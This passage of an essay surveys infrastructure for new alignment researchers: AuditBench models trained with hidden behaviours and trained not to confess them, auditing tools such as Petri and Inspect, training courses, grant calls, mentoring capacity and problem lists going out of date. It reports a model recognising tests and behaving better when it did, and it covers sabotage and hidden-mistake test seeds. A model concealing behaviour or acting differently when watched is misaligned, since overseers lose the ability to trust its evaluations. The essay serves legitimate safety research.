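Benchmarks and prize competitions would not help much with questions such as what a "feature" in a neural network is, whether alignment is more like Irving's Adversaria or his Basinland, or whether a safety case rests on reasonable assumptions about human error. Researchers disagree about what would count as an answer, so judges would have to settle much of the problem before they could choose a winner. People usually make progress on such questions by arguing with someone experienced for months and changing the question several times, which takes a research lead's time.

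## Shared code, test models and training courses

To get a first result, a newcomer needs not only a scoring rule but also a model that shows the fault they want to study, code that can read the model's internal activity, and practice using the model and the code.

### One experiment, with and without prepared tools

To test whether reading a model's internal activity helps an auditor find hidden behaviour, a machine-learning engineer needs a model organism, which here means a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour. With an ordinary public model, nobody could tell whether the auditor was right, because nobody knows what behaviour it hides.

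Test models take a lot of work to make. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users. They taught each behaviour to some models with 6,000 conversations, half of which showed it, and to others with 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed it. The models often confessed when asked, so the team collected prompts that drew out confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models again on the new answers.

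Next, the engineer has to write hooks, small pieces of code that each copy or change the numbers passing through one point in a network. Then the engineer has to collect prompts, measure how often an auditor succeeds without seeing inside the model, and decide what counts as success. For example, the engineer has to decide whether the guess that a model flatters users counts as correct if the model defers to them.

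Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and scoring code, along with an AI auditing agent. The agent chats with a model, uses any extra tool the researcher provides, and then makes ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour. Another language model checks whether any guess is correct.

| Step | Without prepared tools | With prepared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generate thousands of examples, train a model on them, then train it not to confess | Download a released model |
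| Hooks | Write and check code for this model's architecture | Load the model in a library that already has hooks |
| Data | Write prompts that might reveal the behaviour | Start from the released data |
| Baseline | Build an auditor and run it without the new method | Run the released agent and compare the result with the published one |
| Scoring | Define a correct guess and check each one by hand | Use the released scoring code |

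The work in the middle column might take a good engineer two or three months and the work in the last column a week or two, though both figures are guesses. The engineer still has to decide what to look for inside the model and work out why an attempt failed.

The published results also save researchers some wasted effort. With only ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that did not. Sparse autoencoders made little difference, and pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and explaining why would make a good second project.

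Having many test models matters as much as having one ready. The best tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on those trained on conversations. An engineer who trained a single model would probably have used one of these methods, and could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the tool. Even 56 models may not be enough, because they all play the same fictional assistant. Their planted secrets may also differ from real ones, as may the obedient lies in the lie-detector example.

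### How the main tools work

Neel Nanda's TransformerLens library provides hooks for reading and changing a model's internal activations. Researchers commonly use it for activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" and on "The Eiffel Tower is in", copies the activations at one point from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that point probably carries information about the location.

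Early versions of the TransformerLens library contained their own implementation of every supported model, so an experiment written once would run on all of them. But *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that each new architecture took significant work and that support for new models lagged behind the field. The version released in April 2026 keeps a model's original code and adds an adapter that specifies where each component is. One adapter can serve every model with the same architecture, so adapters for 48 architectures cover about 9,000 models.

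In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer directed people working with sparse autoencoders to a separate library, SAELens. Dumas's *nnterp* (2025) is another standard interface for interpretability work.

UK AISI's *Inspect* has ready-made parts for building tests of model behaviour. Each test combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A newcomer can change one part without changing the others. A companion collection has more than 200 finished tests. *Inspect* also supports sandboxes, isolated environments where an AI agent can run code without damaging anything else.

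Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, automates more of the work. The Decoder reports that it is based on Inspect. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", such as "see whether the model hides its own mistake from a manager". An auditor model invents the details, plays the manager and simulates any tools, while the model under test responds. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic claims that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on effort, but a careful researcher would still read some conversations to check the judge's scores.

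### What the adoption figures show

More than 50 people contributed to Inspect in its first months, and UK AISI put the number above 240 in June 2026. Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying that some of the features would have taken it months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. These two decisions are better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than the number of contributors, because both organisations could have built their own tools. However, both examples come from UK AISI's own announcement, which was unlikely to feature anyone who had tried Inspect and given up.

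A commenter on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, counted over 500 public code repositories that depend on TransformerLens. Petri has spread mostly through institutions. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In a 2026 study in which AI agents did alignment research, Anthropic used Petri to check the agents' best method.

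None of these figures measures how much sooner newcomers got a result. A repository may contain a published paper, an abandoned project or homework, and a contributor may have fixed only one typo. Users of a library that can load 9,000 models may study only a few dozen of them. A better test would give the tools to half of a group of newcomers and compare their progress with that of the other half, much as Microsoft did with its new hires.

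### What a training course adds

Newcomers also have to learn to use the tools. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time course in London. An optional first week covers neural networks, the next three cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and the last is for a small project. Participants work in pairs on coding exercises, such as building GPT-2 from scratch, and can ask a teaching assistant for help when they get stuck.

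Among the 26 people who finished the eighth course, which ended in June 2026, average self-rated skill out of 10 rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The participants didn't take a test, and people who have just worked hard for five weeks may overrate their skills.

ARENA also asked participants how many weeks they would have needed to learn each week's material as well on their own. The figures for the seventh course come from ARENA's report on the group that finished in February 2026.

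| One week of the course | Seventh course: weeks alone | Eighth course: weeks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.4 | 9.6 |

If the estimates are right, teaching cuts the time needed to learn the material by more than half, except in evaluations, where it saves very little. It is unclear why the interpretability figure fell. AI models may have become better tutors, but some people in the eighth course also got only about halfway through that week's material, so they had less to learn on their own to match it. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than faster learning.

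The job figures are weak evidence about the course's effect. On the last day of the eighth course, six people had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course. Most of the others were applying or planned to apply, so later results would be more informative.

A course like this would also struggle to respond quickly to an accident. ARENA opened applications for its eighth course on 24 February, received 571, and started teaching on 25 May, so admission took longer than the course itself. In total, 55 people finished the seventh and eighth courses, and 1,000 newcomers would fill about 36 courses of that size.

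Money would probably be easier to find than teaching assistants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) announced a grant of £817,200. If that paid for three courses of about 28 people, each place cost nearly £10,000, and 1,000 places would cost about £10 million. A worried government could find that much in a week, but it couldn't find dozens of good teaching assistants as quickly. The exercises are online, so people could start without a place, though one participant doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone.

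### How short ramp-up could be

Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability has three stages. The first is learning the basics, which he limits to a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, so that people don't get stuck reading papers. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each. He advises people to try another approach if they have learned nothing from the current one in two hours. In the third stage, people work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project after each one unless it looks really promising.

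With two or three sprints, the whole path takes roughly 8 to 14 weeks. An experienced machine-learning researcher could go faster, since they already know how to train models and run experiments. They might need a week each on interpretability and evaluations, two weeks of small projects, and one or two sprints, for a total of five to eight weeks. Nobody seems to have timed this, and Nanda warns that researchers from other fields still have to relearn some of their instincts.

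Results from supervised programmes suggest the estimate is at least possible. Nanda reports that people new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months with him at MATS, where they meet a supervisor every week. LASR Labs, a supervised programme in London, says NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 group. But these programmes choose their participants carefully, and some participants already have training. ARENA lists MATS and LASR among the places its alumni go next, so for some people its course is only the start of their training.

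The three months assumed in the earlier calculation therefore look realistic for experienced machine-learning researchers with a supervisor, and optimistic for most other people. Cutting the three months to two would raise the prepared total from 2,700 useful months to 3,000, a gain of only 11%. Research judgement takes longer to develop, because people may wait months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. Nanda advises leaving this skill until later and starting with a problem from a mentor or a small extension of someone else's paper.

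### Keeping the tools working

Popular research tools can depend on very few people. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, who then maintained TransformerLens, asked on Manifund for $10,000 to work on the new version for two months. He estimated that $30,000 would keep the library going for the rest of the year, or about $60 for each of the 500 repositories that used it. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later found the rest of the money. Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer had to step back. If thousands of new users had arrived that month, their bug reports would have gone to a maintainer who had just started.

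Updates also create work for users. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse. The new version does this only if the user asks, so a newcomer following an old tutorial could get different internal numbers without knowing why. Courses need upkeep too, and ARENA said it hoped to hire someone full-time to keep its exercises current.

Researchers may have software that loads the latest model but only methods made for older ones. Most interpretability methods are designed to study the single pass through a network that produces one token (a word or part of a word). A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each depending on the ones before. Nanda thinks researchers need to rethink many existing methods because of this, and that the field has neglected the problem.

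In May 2026, Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that others would trust its results. Meridian's founder also created Inspect, so two of the main auditing tools now depend partly on the same small group of people.

### Access to models and computing power

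Hooks require the model's weights, which the companies with the strongest models mostly keep private. Outsiders can run Petri or Inspect on such models through paid access, but usually only after release. UK AISI tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, but an academic who joined the field after an accident would be unlikely to get such access. A company might also withdraw the model that caused the accident, which is the one newcomers would most want to study.

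The main AuditBench models are public, but they have 70 billion parameters and take up about 140 gigabytes each, too much for the single 80-gigabyte card in the lie-detector example. When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, its new loading system had no tested way to spread a model over several cards. The AuditBench team also released 14-billion-parameter versions that need only 28 gigabytes, but the 35.5% baseline comes from the larger models, so the engineer would need a new baseline for the smaller ones.

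Running the tests costs money as well. Sheshadri and colleagues audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool. Testing one new tool this way takes 896 audits, in which the auditing agent alone writes about 22 million tokens. A newcomer could start with the four models that share one behaviour, which would take 64 audits and about 1.6 million tokens. While developing its tools, the team used cheaper checks on 12 of the models, because full runs for every design choice were impractical.

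UK AISI says that teams attempting serious evaluations usually build their supporting systems from scratch, including places to run untrusted code and ways to track calls to AI companies' models. Its *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, explains how the institute built its own systems and links to some of the code. This spares a new group much of the design work, but it still has to pay for computers, though some grants include computing credits.

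### When everyone uses the same tools

Tools also influence which questions people ask. Petri's default seeds cover a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of Petri runs with those seeds, it found the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of audits, slightly less often than with chat alone. The effect varied widely between behaviours. The agent found the models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 audits with the Petri results and 17 without them, but it found a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 of 64 with them and 60 without. If every newcomer used Petri with its original settings, they would probably all miss the same things.

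Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. The third version can run a test with the real instructions and surrounding software that a model is deployed with, but the model's developers are the most likely to have these.

A whole field can crowd around one method, as happened with sparse autoencoders. In his guide, Nanda described a fad for papers that made small improvements to them or just tried them on another task, and he counted some of his own work among these papers. He still considers the method useful when a researcher doesn't know what to look for. But newcomers who learn the field from published papers may not realise that interest has shifted, and ready-made code makes another such paper easy to start.

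Petri's users can write their own seeds without writing code. Writing seeds could be a good first task for people from outside machine learning, because a nurse or a bank auditor knows ways of hiding a mistake at work that an AI researcher might not think to test.

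## Grant calls, supervision and the shortage of research leads

Prepared problems and tools help in an emergency only if people want to work with them. Grant calls offer some evidence of whether people do, because the funder publicly describes the research it wants, offers to pay for it, and sees who applies. OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and UK AISI have each run a large call of this kind since the end of 2023, and all three invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply.

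### Three invitations to outsiders

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. The suggested directions included interpretability, scalable oversight and "weak-to-strong generalization", the study of how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. The call opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 18 February 2024 (Aschenbrenner, 2023). OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of closing, so applicants would have waited at most about three months.

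OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how many projects it funded. The best available evidence is a winner's announcement, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), which puts the acceptance rate below 2%. If that is right and the average grant was $200,000, OpenAI funded about 50 projects out of more than 2,500 applications. But the average is a guess, and winners have an incentive to quote low acceptance rates. OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the deadline, which probably made the results harder to track.

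In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a larger call, a *Request for Proposals* that described 21 research areas, and set aside roughly $40 million for it over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which was open even to people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Open Philanthropy called the exercise partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas on its list as favourites and encouraged applicants to avoid three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The last two are probably the least clearly specified areas on the list. Open Philanthropy explained that it had leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't trying to rank areas by importance. A shortage of people who can judge research can therefore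 limit which areas newcomers are encouraged to work on.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Those totals cover all its grants in the area, not just those made through the call. The number of grants also differs from the number of researchers, because one person can receive several. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two through the call, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI.

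UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

| | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | Alignment Project |
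|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | December 2023 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | $10 million | About $40 million planned | £27 million |
| Size of each grant | $100,000 to $2 million | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | No figure | No figure | Over 800 |
| Awards | No figure; under 2% of applicants, according to one winner | No figure for the call alone | 60, or about 7.5% of applicants |

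### What the applications are evidence of

Far more people are willing to do funded alignment research than there are places. UK AISI turned down more than 740 applications, including 41 that had passed its first assessment of relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Hundreds applied without an accident to prompt them, which partly answers the doubt about whether researchers would come after one.

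The figures are weaker evidence that people would take up listed problems. Applicants can write 300 words in an afternoon, and the chance of a large grant gives them a good reason to describe their existing work as alignment. For example, UK AISI is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test whether an optimiser that Silverstein developed with a colleague makes training easier to predict and steer. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The project may well be good alignment research, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a problem because it was on a list.

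It is also unclear how many of the winners were new to alignment. In *The Alignment Project*, a notice on the government's grants website, UK AISI welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject, but its announcement of the awards doesn't give the newcomers' share. The announcement describes three projects. One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, so its leaders are not newcomers. The second is the optimiser project, and the third belongs to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT.

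Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi will lead a study of the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The leaders of four of the five projects built their reputations outside alignment, though Van Roy and Ganguli had long worked on machine learning. If all four count as newcomers, then newcomers lead at least four of the 60 projects, or about 7%. The real share is probably much higher, but these five projects are a poor basis for estimating it, because UK AISI chose its examples to show the range of the projects and Stanford was advertising its own staff. A proper estimate would require checking what every project leader had published before July 2025.

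Nobody can yet say how useful the funded work is, because UK AISI announced the awards only in early 2026. The 41 shortlisted teams it turned down could be a good comparison group. In two years, someone could check how many of them did the research anyway and how their results compare with those of the funded teams.

### Calls that close

When UK AISI announced the awards, it said the next round would open in summer 2026. In March it still expected this, according to the project's website, *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI later wrote there that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round would have had to submit it elsewhere.

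A grant call is useful in an emergency only if it is open or can reopen quickly. Open Philanthropy wanted to reopen its call and perhaps keep it open permanently, but it had only three grantmakers for technical AI safety and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, according to its late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. If those three people handled all 200 grants that year, each approved more than one a week on average, and they also had to read the proposals they rejected.

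Hiring more grantmakers takes experienced people away from research. The most senior of the advertised jobs typically called for at least five years of relevant experience, and people with that background could often lead a research team instead. Coefficient Giving also competes with AI companies, where some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. It has found some junior help through MATS, whose fellows can work at Coefficient Giving as trainee grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellow might write a section of a future grant call, which usually requires a long literature review and conversations with many outside researchers.

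UK AISI's timetable is a useful guide to how fast a government can award grants. According to *How to apply*, UK AISI gave researchers six weeks to apply and planned to send out the first decisions a week after the deadline. Reading 800 applications in that week, at 20 minutes each, would take seven people working full time. The awards came about six months after the call opened. After an accident, a funder could skip some steps, but it would also have many more applications to read.

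### Why research leads are scarce

Alignment research needs people who can direct it, as well as money and applicants. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd argues that the field can't run more projects at once mainly because it has too few research leads. Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks it is relatively easy to train or hire contributors, the people who carry out the experiments. A lead also has to "own" a threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would help prevent it). Adding contributors can speed up an existing project, but starting a new one requires another lead.

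Kidd gives several examples. Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. Few people founded alignment organisations despite great interest in the field. MIRI, after a long hiring freeze, hired five people as soon as one new researcher joined. The MIRI case is the most persuasive, since it suggests the five were available and lacked only someone to work with. But these are anecdotes from 2023, and Kidd's organisation exists to provide mentoring, so he has some incentive to think mentoring is what the field lacks.

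He expected courses such as ARENA to be easy to copy because they depend on machine-learning tutors rather than alignment researchers. Far more people can teach someone to build GPT-2 than can tell them whether their research question matters. A research lead's judgement is harder to teach because alignment has little of what Kidd calls "ground truth", and an experiment can succeed even if its question is unimportant.

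Coefficient Giving wrote in a letter that, by early 2025, the main limits on technical safety research were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful approaches. This supports Kidd's view that problems are easier to find than people, although it's unclear from the letter whether the missing talent was research leads or contributors.

### How many newcomers a mentor takes on

MATS has the best data on mentoring. Its *Summer 2026* describes the largest MATS programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The earlier calculation assumed that each lead could supervise five newcomers, or ten with good preparation. At the MATS ratio, 60 leads would supervise only 72 people, and the total with good preparation would fall from 2,700 useful months to 324.

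This ratio probably reflects mentors' other commitments more than the number of people they could supervise. Most mentors have full-time research jobs. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center. If each newcomer takes two hours a week, including the time to read their work, a lead who spends half of a 40-hour week on supervision could take on ten. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows in total, but few people have chosen to mentor on that scale.

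If each of the 100 mentors agreed to take five people after an accident, 500 newcomers would have a supervisor. But many mentors work for AI companies, which might want them to work on the response to the accident. People planning for an influx could ask employers now whether they would let staff mentor, and for how many hours a week.

Research managers can do some of a mentor's work. At MATS they meet most fellows weekly, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. They also coach fellows on productivity and help them submit papers, according to *Applying to MATS*. They don't need years of experience in alignment. One joined MATS in December 2025 after a decade as a data scientist at Uber, according to Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive is married to her. Training a reserve of research managers would be a sensible part of preparing for an influx, because it would leave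 research leads more time for the judgements only they can make.

One group of MATS mentors also has a good way of handing out problems. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects they want done. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they choose, and whoever pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor. This produces an up-to-date list of problems with a supervisor for each, but the number of willing supervisors limits its length.

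MATS has grown steadily, but more slowly than an emergency would require. Its funder made a first grant to the project in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now admits 4% to 7% of applicants, so 120 places would correspond to about 1,700 to 3,000 applications. In 2026 it expanded capacity by adding a third annual cohort. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists an application deadline of 7 June for that cohort and a start date of 28 September, 16 weeks later.

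MATS runs three cohorts a year, but some mentors may not be able to take on new people for each one. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with ongoing mentoring. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied to continue. Even carefully chosen people often need supervision for much longer than the three-month ramp-up in the calculation.

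MATS said in a mailing-list announcement that it had trained more than 450 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. If 10% of all 450 had done so, MATS would have produced about 45 founders. This is only a rough guide to the number of research leads, since some leads run teams inside existing organisations and some founders may not direct research. MATS also took years to train this many people, and many who can get through such a selective process would probably have entered the field anyway.

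### Scientists who already lead a group

Some of the researchers who arrive in an influx could also supervise others. Bergemann and Morris, for example, have spent decades choosing research questions and training economists, so they don't need an alignment researcher to teach them how to do research. If 60 established scientists each brought three members of their own group, 180 people could start with a supervisor they already knew. The Alignment Project partly relies on established scientists to supervise their own teams. Each funded team can also discuss its ideas with a researcher who knows alignment, which takes much less of that researcher's time than supervising every team member would.

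The reply works best for the parts of research judgement that carry over between fields. An experienced scientist can tell when a proof has a gap, when a student is stuck, and when a project should stop. Knowing whether a result would make an AI system safer is a different skill. Bergemann and Morris, for instance, plan to study "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to build AI systems that remember or deliberately forget. Deleting a stored conversation is easy, but removing knowledge from a trained model is so difficult that Open Philanthropy listed it as an open research area. An economist could write a model that assumes AI systems can forget perfectly, and someone who has tried to make a model forget could point out the problem in a short conversation.

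Experience can also mislead. According to UK AISI, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who advises the Alignment Project, favours methods with provable guarantees because AI is an attractive target for attackers. That preference is right if alignment is a security problem, as in Irving's Adversaria, but a partial solution that a cryptographer would reject might be good enough in his Basinland.

Established scientists are therefore a better source of extra research leads than the shortage of MATS mentors suggests, provided that someone from alignment advises them early. But they would take longer than students to move into the field, because most already have doctoral students, teaching and grants, and changing fields has other drawbacks.

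### When alignment work makes models more capable

Newcomers also need someone to judge whether a project could do harm. Kidd writes, without giving figures, that a lot of shovel-ready alignment research is "dual-use", meaning that it can make AI systems more capable as well as safer. For example, learning from human comparisons began partly as safety research and later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT.

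The optimiser project at Stanford is a current example. It aims to make training more predictable, but the researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If the result made training 20% cheaper, a developer could buy 25% more training for the same money (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If developers were quadrupling their training compute every year, it would normally take about two months to grow by 25% (12 × ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.9). In the worst case, where every developer adopts the result and none would have found it alone, it would bring more powerful systems forward by about two months. A newcomer has no good way to judge whether the extra predictability is worth that.

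Some of the most convenient starter projects raise the same problem. One idea on Anthropic's list is to test how much a model improves on hard maths problems after training on easy ones. A newcomer could start this within days, and it is relevant to training AI systems to do work that people can't check. But a method that worked very well would also give every developer a cheaper way to train stronger models. The lie-detector experiment carries less of this risk, since reading a model's activations doesn't make the model better at maths.

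Avoiding all dual-use work would be a mistake. Companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, and they employ so many capable researchers that they would soon find many of the same improvements anyway. The trade-off depends on how much a result helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, how soon someone else would find it, and whether the researcher can publish the safety part alone.

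Kidd argues that contributors don't have to care about reducing risk as much as leads do, so more people can contribute. Relying on such contributors is reasonable when a lead chooses the project and reads the paper before publication. It is much riskier when hundreds of people work unsupervised from a public list and the papers most likely to get them jobs are those that improve capabilities.

The people who write problem lists can do some of this work in advance by leaving out the worst cases and noting beside each remaining problem who else might use the answer. They can't predict every result, so a list should also name someone to consult before publishing. If 600 newcomers each needed one hour of advice, 60 leads would each spend ten hours giving it.

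## How quickly prepared problems go out of date

A good problem can lose its value before a new researcher starts on it. Someone else may solve it, developers may replace the systems it concerns, or the field may decide it was the wrong question.

The simplest way for a prepared problem to go out of date is for someone to solve it. In December 2022, Nanda asked in his list whether anyone could reverse-engineer a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez published a detailed answer in October 2023. They found that the model handles the digits in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. A newcomer who took up the question today would be repeating their work, although it would still be good practice.

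New models can make a problem obsolete without anyone solving it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model behaved well because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Anyone who had planned to spend that autumn lowering the rate on those tests would have needed a new problem. They could have worked on how to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, which was a better problem and still unsolved.

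The best example of researchers changing their minds is sparse autoencoders, which first made Nanda's list look out of date and then fell out of favour themselves.

### Nanda's withdrawal note

On 19 July 2024, 19 months after the first post of *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda added a note saying that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He said it lacked sparse autoencoders, for example, which he considered one of the more interesting areas at the time. He hoped to write a second version one day. Most of the list had become outdated without anyone solving it, since at most about 15% of the problems had any recorded work by then.

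A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 of them per token at each layer. Models seem to store far more concepts than that by letting the concepts overlap, so a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. Its first half turns the activations x into a much longer list f, with perhaps 16,384 entries, none of them negative. Its second half tries to rebuild the original activations from f. In a simple version, training minimises

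|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second makes it costly to use many entries at once, so most of them are zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. If this works, a person can read the texts that activate one entry and see what concept it stands for.

Researchers showed in autumn 2023 that sparse autoencoders worked on language models, which was too late for Nanda's list. By April 2024, the two main goals of his team at Google DeepMind were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study their basic properties, according to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024).

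The team's enthusiasm lasted about a year. In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests. They trained several detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak and on harmless requests that looked harmful. A linear probe, which uses all the activations directly, was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder entry couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

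Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because other groups were getting similar results; their own experiment wouldn't have been enough. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. Nanda was a co-author of both papers. His team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though it didn't consider them useless.

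If Nanda had written his second version in July 2024, much of it would presumably have been about sparse autoencoders, and he would have wanted to revise it within a year. The closest thing to a successor, the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, came out as a preprint in January 2025 and in a journal that September. Nanda's team changed its priorities between those two dates.

By the end of 2025 the team had also given up its larger goal of reverse-engineering models completely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December the team recommended starting with a safety goal and a measurable task on a current model, and trying the simplest methods first. Its example was Sonnet 4.5, where the direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting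 prompts, and sparse autoencoders hadn't produced anything better. By June 2026 the team had dropped "Mech", short for "mechanistic", from the title of its series, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, and the newest posts covered models that recognise tests, agents that compare two models, and the effect of training data on Gemini's safety.

Other researchers disagree with this influential team. Some objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Anthropic is still building tools to read activations, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that turns them into ordinary text. A newcomer in 2026 would therefore get different advice from different experts, and any one expert's problem list would mostly reflect that expert's view.

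### Which research agendas last

Arb Research, a research consultancy, has surveyed technical AI safety every year since 2023. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links by research agenda, partly to help new researchers see their options and the standing criticisms of each. The table compares five agendas in that edition with their earlier history.

| Agenda | Earlier history | In the 2025 review | Change |
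|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment programme | Began in July 2023 | No named successor | Stopped |
| Debate between AI systems | Proposed in 2018 | Several new papers | Persisted |
| AI control: getting useful work safely from models that may be working against their operators | First major paper in December 2023 | Researchers at Redwood Research, UK AISI and three large AI companies | Grew |
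| Reverse-engineering neural networks | Already popular in 2022 | Pragmatic interpretability is a separate agenda | Split |
| Inoculation prompting: asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit | None | Four papers | New |

These five can't establish a rate of turnover. Counting names across all the editions wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because a renamed agenda would look like one that stopped and another that started. Arb also spent only about two hours on each entry, and says that its authors aren't specialists in most of the subjects and mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about.

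The table suggests that a question can last longer than the people and methods used to study it. Superalignment has ended, but the 2025 review still lists new papers on weak-to-strong generalization, one of the directions in the Superalignment grant call. Interpretability researchers are still trying to find out whether a model is deceiving people, as Nanda was in 2022, but with different tools. The five problems from 2016 have lasted partly because they are so broad, but their breadth also makes them hard to start on.

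### Problems that AI agents can do

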